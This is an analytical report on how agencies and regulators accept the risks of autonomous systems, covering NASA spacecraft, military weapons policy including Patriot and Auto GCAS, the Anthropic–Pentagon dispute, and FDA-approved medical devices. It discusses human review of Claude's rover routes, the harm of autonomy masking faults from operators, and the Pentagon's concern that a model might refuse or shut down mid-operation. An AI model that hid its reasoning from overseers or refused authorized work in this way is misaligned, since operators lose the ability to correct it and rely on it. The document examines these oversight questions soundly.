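This comparison exaggerates how much risk autonomy removed, because NASA would probably have chosen a flatter site if the system had not been available. Compared with landing at a flatter site, the main benefit was access to better rocks, and the landing risk might have been about the same. The successful landing is also weak evidence that the estimates were right, because success was only about 1.2 times as likely with a 99% chance as with an 80% or 85% chance.

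On the surface of Mars, Perseverance uses its cameras to map the terrain ahead and chooses a path around obstacles. In 2023, Verma and colleagues reported that this system had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year (nearly two Earth years). The older rover Opportunity had used autonomous navigation for only 2.4 km in 14 years. Perseverance's longest drive without human review was about 700 metres.

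Operators can limit the risk of autonomous driving by marking areas where a rover must stay or must not go, as Nesnas and colleagues describe. Unlike a lander, a rover can also stop and wait for help, which usually means losing a day of work rather than the mission.

In December 2025, NASA also tried using AI to choose the rover's waypoints, the places it should pass through. Engineers normally choose these by studying images of the terrain, but Anthropic's Claude chose them for drives on December 8 and 10. Engineers reviewed the routes and ran them through a computer simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending the commands to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

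Claude had no authority to act alone on these drives, since people approved its plan before the rover moved. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. Using Claude this way could save labour, and it adds little risk as long as the engineers examine the routes carefully. If they became complacent, the rover would depend more heavily on the simulation and its own ability to avoid obstacles.

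### DART and the velocity it could not measure

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on April 15, 2005. It was a different spacecraft from the DART that hit an asteroid in 2022. The $110 million craft was supposed to approach an old communications satellite, manoeuvre around it for several hours and leave, without human help. About 11 hours into the flight, it bumped into the satellite at about 1.5 metres per second, and soon afterwards it began to shut down because it was almost out of fuel. Both craft survived, but DART achieved none of its objectives for operating close to the satellite.

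NASA's mishap board traced the failure to navigation. DART's satellite navigation receiver measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 36 metres in a minute. Whenever the software's estimate of position differed too much from the measured position, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's measurements. The faulty velocity then made the new estimate drift too. This cycle repeated every few minutes, and DART wasted fuel correcting course errors that were only partly real.

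The navigation errors also made DART narrowly miss a point it had to reach before its close-range sensor would start supplying distances. DART's collision-avoidance system relied on the same faulty navigation data. When DART hit the satellite, its computer estimated that the spacecraft was 130 metres away and retreating.

Engineers assumed that DART's receiver measured velocity accurately. Its error was already known and a correction existed, but the team never installed it. Tests did not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, so more hours of the same simulation would have produced a longer clean record without making DART safer.

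NASA had set up DART as a cheap, high-risk demonstration with limited oversight of its contractor, and didn't adequately reconsider this when DART became more important to its plans for returning to the Moon. NASA had also accepted a craft that could not receive commands from the ground, so controllers could see that DART was using too much fuel but couldn't intervene. Distance didn't rule out a command link, since a radio signal reaches Earth orbit in a fraction of a second. Leaving it out made the mission a stricter test of autonomy, but removed a safeguard when there was the least evidence that the software worked.

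Today's requirement to review the assumptions behind each accepted risk might have helped, but only if someone had written down the assumption about velocity, and people often leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention.

### Why agencies keep choosing proven technology

Technology that has worked in space has what engineers call flight heritage. Amini and colleagues argue that competition for funding pushes teams towards such technology, because proposals that use it look less risky. This makes it hard for autonomous systems to gain heritage, because few missions use them. In 1980, a NASA study group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan had already called the agency's use of computer science and machine intelligence "conservative and unimaginative".

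Amini and colleagues have a professional interest in spacecraft autonomy, but the incentives they describe are plausible. A manager whose new software destroys a probe will have to explain the loss in public, while a manager who leaves the software out won't be asked about the discoveries a more autonomous probe might have made. Amini and colleagues therefore recommend that NASA also assess the risk of leaving new technology out.

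One argument for caution is that most lost missions cannot be repaired, and the next chance to visit the same place may be decades away. Nesnas and colleagues also take seriously the argument that people on Earth have more expertise and computing power than any spacecraft. Signals take only hours to cross the solar system, and Cassini, which orbited Saturn for 13 years, was very successful with people making most of the decisions.

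This argument is good for missions in predictable surroundings with time to spare. It is weaker for a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which would have to collect samples from an unknown surface before its power ran out, and for a proposed Mercury lander, which would have to work through the night with no contact for six weeks. Cassini's record provides little evidence about such missions.

Autonomy can also make a spacecraft harder to supervise. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) points out that planning software may mask a weakening component by arranging tasks around it. If a battery is losing capacity, for example, the software might schedule fewer observations. Instead of comparing the results with a fixed list of commands, operators would have to find out which tasks the software chose and why. Castano and colleagues consider users' trust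 one of the biggest barriers to autonomy. They propose tools to reconstruct and explain the software's decisions, and distrust is partly justified until such tools exist.

NASA tends to adopt autonomy only where a mission can't do without it. It therefore lets software control landings, where a mistake can destroy the mission in seconds, but often doesn't let it do routine work, where people could correct many mistakes the next day. Even a small benefit can justify autonomy if the added risk is smaller, so the complaint that NASA is too cautious is most convincing for tasks like choosing rocks to photograph and least convincing for irreversible manoeuvres that people on Earth could control.

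### What demonstration missions can and can't prove

A demonstration mission tests new technology where failure would cost less. Suppose unflown software would save a $2 billion mission $40 million but has a 5% chance of destroying it. The expected loss is $100 million, so the mission's managers should reject the software. If a $60 million demonstration could reduce the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $20 million, leaving a net benefit of $20 million. That is less than the demonstration would cost, but if ten such missions would use the software, their combined benefit would be $200 million, and the agency should fund the demonstration.

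The calculation shows why cautious decisions by individual missions can add up to a bad policy for the agency. It also shows why the agency has to fund demonstrations centrally, since each mission would do better to wait for another to try autonomy first.

A demonstration can sometimes travel with a larger mission. Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, which had to fly itself because of the signal delay. NASA planned up to five flights, and the rover's main objectives did not depend on any of them. Ingenuity flew 72 times before it damaged its rotor blades in January 2024. Amini and colleagues suggest using spacecraft that have finished their main missions for demonstrations, as NASA did with Earth Observing-1.

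One successful demonstration flight can't establish a low failure rate. A demonstration is more useful for exposing faults that ground tests missed, as Remote Agent's did, and for measuring how close the system came to its limits. It also has to resemble the later missions, because a navigation system that works near the Moon may fail near a small asteroid with an irregular shape and weak gravity.

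Amini and colleagues say that successful demonstrations of autonomy, such as Remote Agent, have not led to routine use on science missions. One reason is that autonomy affects the whole spacecraft. A project can replace one camera with a better one fairly easily, but software that plans the spacecraft's activities has to work with its power supply, instruments, communications and fault protection, and the operators need new procedures. Simpler functions are easier to reuse. Deep Space 1, which flew Remote Agent, also tested a system for navigating by camera, and Deep Impact later used a version of that system to hit its comet.

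NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team (ANDRAT)* (2024) found that no spacecraft had yet navigated autonomously through several phases of a mission. It attributed the slow adoption mainly to cost, perception and technology. The team recommended sending a spacecraft, possibly small and inexpensive, from low Earth orbit to the Moon. The spacecraft would correct its own course, enter lunar orbit and stay there. Its autonomy would be limited so that operators could see which situations still required them to intervene. The team also recommended extra funding for science missions that adopt autonomous navigation, which would compensate the first missions for taking a risk that mostly benefits later ones.

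## How militaries accept the risk of autonomous systems

A weapon that picks the wrong target can kill friendly troops or civilians. The US military has two procedures for accepting this risk. A general safety standard determines how thoroughly engineers must check a system's software and which official may accept the risk that remains. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use.

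### More control requires more checking

The safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, the source of the military severity and probability ratings described earlier. The Department of Defense issued this edition in 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to September 27, 2023. A working group was considering a new edition in 2024, but in May 2026 a Department of the Air Force safety rule, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still referred to MIL-STD-882E.

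Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. New software has no such record, and its faults may appear only in unusual situations. The standard therefore rates software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The ratings run from 1, which requires the most checking, to 5, which requires none.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
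|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: a person or another system must complete its commands, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: it only supplies safety information that helps an operator decide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
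| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 drops the analysis of the code, and level 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Level 4 requires only safety testing.

The severity is Catastrophic for the missile battery that might mistake a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. If the software can fire before anyone has time to stop it, it is in category 1 and needs level 1 checks. If an independent safeguard has time to intervene, the software is in category 2 but still needs level 1 checks. If an officer has to press the firing button and there are independent backups, the software is in category 3 and needs level 2 checks.

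If the contractor skips the code analysis of the category 1 software to save six months, the standard classifies the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the analysis or ask the service's top acquisition official, the only person who can accept a High risk, to do so. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager can accept a Medium or Low one.

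If the contractor does all the work and the engineers judge the accident to be Remote, the risk is Serious and the program executive officer must decide whether to accept it. If a second, independent way of identifying aircraft made the accident Improbable, the risk would be Medium and the program manager could accept it.

The system makes it hard for a manager to skip safety work quietly, but a slightly lower probability estimate can move the decision to a manager whose schedule depends on it. The levels also measure effort rather than results. Engineers could analyse every line of code and still not know how often the battery will misidentify a fighter as a missile. This is especially true of a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. When engineers have no supporting analysis, they often assume that the software will fail and check whether the rest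 of the system would still prevent an accident.

### Which weapons need senior approval

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on an aircraft that a pilot chose.

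A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its particular targets, not just a type of target. A drone that attacks one column of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and decides when to fire. If it instead searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, without having to control it by hand.

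Before formal development begins, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon that needs senior review: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces put it into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. NASA, by contrast, makes one person accountable for accepting a risk. Three approvers are more likely to notice a problem, but each can blame the others after an accident.

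At the development stage, the officials look at the design and plans. They must verify that:

- the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator;
- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures;
- there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference;
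- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the armed forces use the weapon, the officials need evidence from tests. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly, and someone must monitor changes in how and where the armed forces use it. Lawyers must review the weapon again.

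The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks, although it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Officials must reduce the risk to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, but the directive states that minimizing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. They therefore have to weigh the military benefit against the risk without a formula.

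The risk of an autonomous weapon is harder to estimate because enemies look for its weaknesses. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks among the causes of failure, and an enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it repeatedly. A long record of success against earlier enemies is therefore weak evidence of how the weapon will perform against the next one. The department's directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but someone still has to judge which changes are substantial.

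### Exemptions for defence against fast attacks

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles and ships, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators. The third is supervised autonomous weapons that defend military drones. The second and third kinds must target objects, such as missiles, rather than people. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. Jamming a drone's radio link could qualify.

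The defensive exemptions make sense if the alternative is letting a missile hit a crowded base. But they depend on what the weapon is meant to attack, and the greatest danger may be that it attacks something else. A supervised battery that defends a base against missiles would normally be exempt even though it could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and approval, and officials are supposed to document the reason for the exemption. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

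The definition of "autonomous weapons" determines which weapons get a senior review, so disagreement about it matters. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that nobody can agree on what the term means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. A designer can avoid the review by having an operator select every target. That may be what the review should encourage, provided the operator has time to examine each target.

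### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials who would normally conduct it requests a waiver. The waiver removes the senior approvals and the list of things those officials must verify. It does not mention the sections that contain the directive's testing rules and the armed services' duty to carry out a legal review.

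Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, has criticized the waiver since the directive first appeared in 2012. Critics fear that officials will use it when they are under the most pressure and have the least evidence. The directive doesn't define urgent need, and almost any weapon can seem urgent during a war. Defenders of the policy, such as Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, see the review as a demanding process that makes senior leaders examine a weapon before anyone uses it. On this view, the waiver is a necessary exception because delays also lead to deaths.

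Whether a waiver is justified depends on what the military could do during the review instead. Suppose a new autonomous weapon would save 20 soldiers a month by destroying enemy rocket launchers. A review would take three months and have a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 people. Waiving the review seems to save 60 lives but cause an expected 10 deaths. But if the same weapon would save 55 soldiers in those three months with operators choosing its targets, full autonomy would save only 5 more, fewer than the 10 expected deaths, and the officials should refuse the waiver. The people killed by the flaw might also be civilians, who gain nothing from using the weapon early.

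By 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. Developers may have built only exempt weapons, they may have avoided autonomy because of the review, or the reviews may have been secret. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is because they don't know how many weapons it has approved, changed or rejected.

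Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell it more about autonomous weapons. A law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. A law for the following year requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver. These laws don't give Congress a veto, but an official who grants a waiver now has to expect questions about it.

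The review's workload may soon grow. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new autonomous warfare command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

### Patriot and the aircraft it mistook for missiles

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the software fires at what it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

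On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British investigation found that the software's rules for recognizing these missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world rather than those expected in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery didn't have all its communications equipment, so it had little information from other units. The battery's crew had to decide quickly and accepted the software's classification.

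On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None*. The Patriot software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

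In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that Patriot units were not well enough connected to other sensors and air-defence units. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

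The task force counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would have issued about four false warnings in addition to nine correct ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew that the software correctly identified friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time might trust its warnings far too much.

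The task force judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Failing to stop a missile can be worse than shooting down an aircraft by mistake. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software stopped a battery in Saudi Arabia from engaging an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Automatic fire should therefore be judged by both the missiles it stopped and the three airmen it helped to kill in 2003, and compared with a battery that asks for human approval except during a heavy attack. Such a battery might have stopped most of the same nine missiles with less danger to aircraft.

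The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. That would probably have helped with the F/A-18, because no one deliberately decided to shoot it down. It is a less convincing remedy for the Tornado, because people decided to fire using the same wrong information as the software. Requiring human approval only before firing at aircraft would not have been enough in either case, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. Operators needed an independent source of information, such as a picture of friendly flights from other radars, and enough practice to notice when the software might be wrong.

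### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Pilots sometimes hit the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of direction or have passed out in a tight turn. Such crashes have caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft.

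The system continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When it calculates that the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

Its engineers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot's mission, and to avoid collisions. Collision avoidance, the system's main purpose, came last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately. An unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or lift the jet into enemy fire. Pilots feared this, and could switch the system off if they expected unwanted activations.

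An expected-value calculation for a single flight can miss the risk that pilots will switch the system off. Suppose an unwanted activation costs $50,000 on average, while preventing a crash is worth $30 million. By Horvitz's formula, the system should act whenever the probability of a crash is above about 0.17%, which could mean almost 600 unwanted activations for every crash it prevents. Few pilots would leave such a system on, so it would prevent few crashes. The engineers instead made the system wait until the last moment, when almost any pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes in return for very few unwanted activations.

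Engineers began working on automatic ground collision avoidance in the 1980s and tested a version on an F-16 in 1998, but the Air Force didn't start installing it on operational F-16s until 2014, partly because pilots distrusted it. The system also had to compete with weapons and other upgrades for money, and older F-16s lacked the digital flight controls it needed. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who passed out during a tight turn in 2016, and the system pulled his jet out of a dive.

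The first installations came 16 years after the 1998 tests. If the early version had worked as well as the later one, which saved more than one pilot a year, installing it right after the tests would have saved at least 16 more lives. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers spent part of that time reducing unwanted activations, and a version that pilots disliked might have delayed acceptance further. But some of the delay had nothing to do with safety.

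Two differences from Patriot's automatic mode also made the case for autonomy simpler: the system protects the pilot who bears the risk of an unwanted pull-up, and most unwanted pull-ups would delay that pilot by a few seconds.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier may forbid a use of its AI that the military considers lawful. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

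Anthropic's main reason for refusing to let its AI power autonomous weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but said the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He told the Pentagon that the company based its restrictions on its knowledge of how its models fail and wasn't second-guessing military operations. The company also said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its values and founding purpose, so better test results might not have settled the whole disagreement.

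The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having authority over the military. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said it had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called to request them in real time. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

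On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designation followed in early March. A law the Pentagon cited defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

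The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The judge also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

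On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

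A model could fail in that way even if its maker has no access to it, because training can teach it to refuse certain requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. But the military version had fewer restrictions, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. Testing should reveal common refusals but may miss rare ones, just as it may miss rare mistakes in choosing targets. Anthropic was worried that a model would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon was worried that one would stop working when people depended on it.

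On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

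The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading AI model in autonomous weapons, so the dispute was mostly about who could authorize such a use later. Directive 3000.09 would require senior review if the Pentagon wanted to build one of these models into an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption or waiver applied. That requirement is one reason to leave the decision to the Pentagon, and another is that its officials know the military need and answer to elected leaders. But the supplier may know more about how the model fails, and the Pentagon can change the directive, which is its own policy, as long as it tells Congress. A contract restriction would remain in force until both sides agreed to remove it. Congress could provide a more durable safeguard by writing the directive's requirements into law, one of the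 options the Congressional Research Service describes.

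## How hospitals and medical regulators approve autonomous care

Two organizations usually have to agree before a machine makes medical decisions alone. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a manufacturer may sell the device for a stated use. A hospital then decides whether to adopt it, for which patients, and who will be liable if it harms someone. The regulator weighs health benefits against health risks. The hospital also has to consider costs and staff, so it may decline to buy a device that the regulator has approved.

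### The manufacturer's risk analysis

Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, last revised in 2019. Under the standard, they trace how a hazard, such as a false negative from retinal screening software, could put someone in a hazardous situation, such as going home untreated, and how that situation could lead to harm.

A manufacturer can estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability of a hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose 1.3% of patients go home with missed disease, and 2% of those lose some sight before their next test. The risk is then about 1 in 4,000 per test.

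The manufacturer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, because the standard sets no numerical limit. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first look for a safer design, then add protective measures such as rejecting blurred photographs, and rely on warnings and training last. If the risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. Those benefits include better health and better patient management, but wage savings alone don't count.

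### How the FDA weighs benefit and risk

Manufacturers have an interest in setting generous limits for their own devices, so the FDA makes its own judgment about new kinds of device. It asks whether the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as its label directs. The agency's 2019 guidance on benefit-risk determinations tells reviewers to consider the size, probability and duration of each benefit, and the severity, probability and duration of each harm. For a diagnostic test, they also consider what happens to patients who get a wrong result. Reviewers take account of alternative treatments and patients' preferences, but they have no formula for combining these factors.

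The evidence usually includes a clinical trial, laboratory tests and studies of whether typical users can operate the device correctly. The FDA tolerates more uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have few alternatives. It can also let a manufacturer collect some evidence after approval, which gets a useful device to patients sooner but exposes them to risks that a longer trial might have revealed.

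The FDA can authorize a device whose benefits and risks are uncertain by attaching conditions. It can limit which patients the device is for, who may use it and with what equipment, or require training and further studies. These conditions bind the manufacturer more than the doctor, who may generally use an authorized device on patients outside the approved group.

### IDx-DR and the patients nobody examines

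Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can often prevent blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

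Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with a few hours of training photographed the participants' eyes for the software to analyse. Experts at a separate reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the software's results with the experts' judgments.

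IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients whom the experts could assess. It detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (a specificity of 89.5%). After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

The trial's targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software beat both, but the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so its true sensitivity could have been slightly below the target.

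The FDA identified three main risks: false negatives that delay treatment, false positives that lead to unnecessary examinations, and poor-quality photographs. It required training for operators and excluded patients who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Any similar device must now meet the same kinds of requirements, including a plan for deciding which software changes need new evidence. To explain the benefit, the agency stressed that about half of people with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year.

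That baseline matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have more than mild disease. With the FDA's figures, and ignoring unusable photographs, the results would be:

| Per 1,000 patients | Everyone told to see a specialist, half go | Everyone tested by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 50 | 87 |
| Disease missed | 50 | 13 |
| Patients without the disease sent to or seen by a specialist | 450 | 94 |

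This assumes that specialists never miss the disease and that patients who see one are as likely to have it as those who don't. The software still finds 37 more cases, with far fewer specialist appointments. If every patient already saw a specialist, the software would miss 13 cases that the specialists would have caught.

But the 50 patients with detected disease in the first column are already seeing a specialist, while the 87 in the second still have to make an appointment. If fewer than about 57% of those 87 see one, the software gets fewer people to a specialist than the old arrangement. A specialist might also notice other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, that IDx-DR doesn't look for.

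Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested whether the software improved access to eye examinations in the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 to the software or to a referral. Everyone offered the software completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. Among patients with an abnormal result from the software, 64% saw an eye specialist. The FDA had authorized the software for adults older than these participants, so hospitals would have to judge for themselves whether to use it for this younger group.

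Autonomy can also free specialists to see the patients who need them. In a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days on which the clinic would act on the software's results. On those days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist per hour, about 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. A clinic whose specialists have spare time would gain less. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. Neither trial was large or long enough to measure how many people kept their sight.

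### SEDASYS and the cost of its safeguards

SEDASYS, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the colon and stomach. It monitored their breathing, blood oxygen and heart, and regularly prompted them to squeeze a handset. If a patient stopped responding or showed signs of trouble, the machine reduced or stopped the drug. It was meant to let a doctor and nurse use propofol without an anaesthetist in the room.

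The main trial, which Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, randomly assigned 1,000 patients to the SEDASYS machine or to the usual sedatives given by the examining doctor's team. Patients on the machine had smaller drops in blood oxygen and recovered faster. But the trial didn't compare the machine with an anaesthetist, the person it would replace in many clinics. It was also too small to measure the rate of very rare life-threatening reactions. Even if none of the roughly 500 patients on the machine had one, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

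An FDA advisory panel supported approving the machine in 2009, but the agency refused in 2010. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, no drug reverses its effects, and its label called for someone trained in general anaesthesia to give it. After an appeal, the FDA approved the machine in 2013 for light to moderate sedation of relatively healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available to help.

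That safeguard addressed the most dangerous failure, but it brought back much of the cost the machine was supposed to remove. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an anaesthetist typically added $600 to $2,000 to a procedure, while the machine would cost about $150. Suppose a clinic does 10 procedures a day in each room and pays $6,000 a day for each anaesthetist:

| Rooms | An anaesthetist in each room | Machine alone | Machine plus one anaesthetist on call |
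|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 6 | $36,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 |

A clinic with one room would lose money by buying the machine, and in a clinic with two, the safeguard would take away two-thirds of the saving. A large hospital that already had an anaesthetist nearby might keep nearly all of the saving. But many clinics already did these procedures without anaesthetists, so for them the machine was an extra expense.

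Few hospitals bought SEDASYS, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016. The safeguard was one reason, but anaesthetists had also campaigned against the machine, and some doctors wanted deeper sedation than it was allowed to give. The FDA may have been right to require the safeguard, since the trial couldn't show that the machine was safe without it. Before spending years on a trial, a manufacturer planning a similar device should estimate the saving with the safeguards a regulator is likely to require.

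### How a hospital committee decides

A committee of doctors, nurses, data specialists, lawyers and managers often makes the hospital's decision. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on hospitals' use of AI. They recommended that hospitals give named people responsibility for AI, test tools on local patients, monitor them after adoption and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

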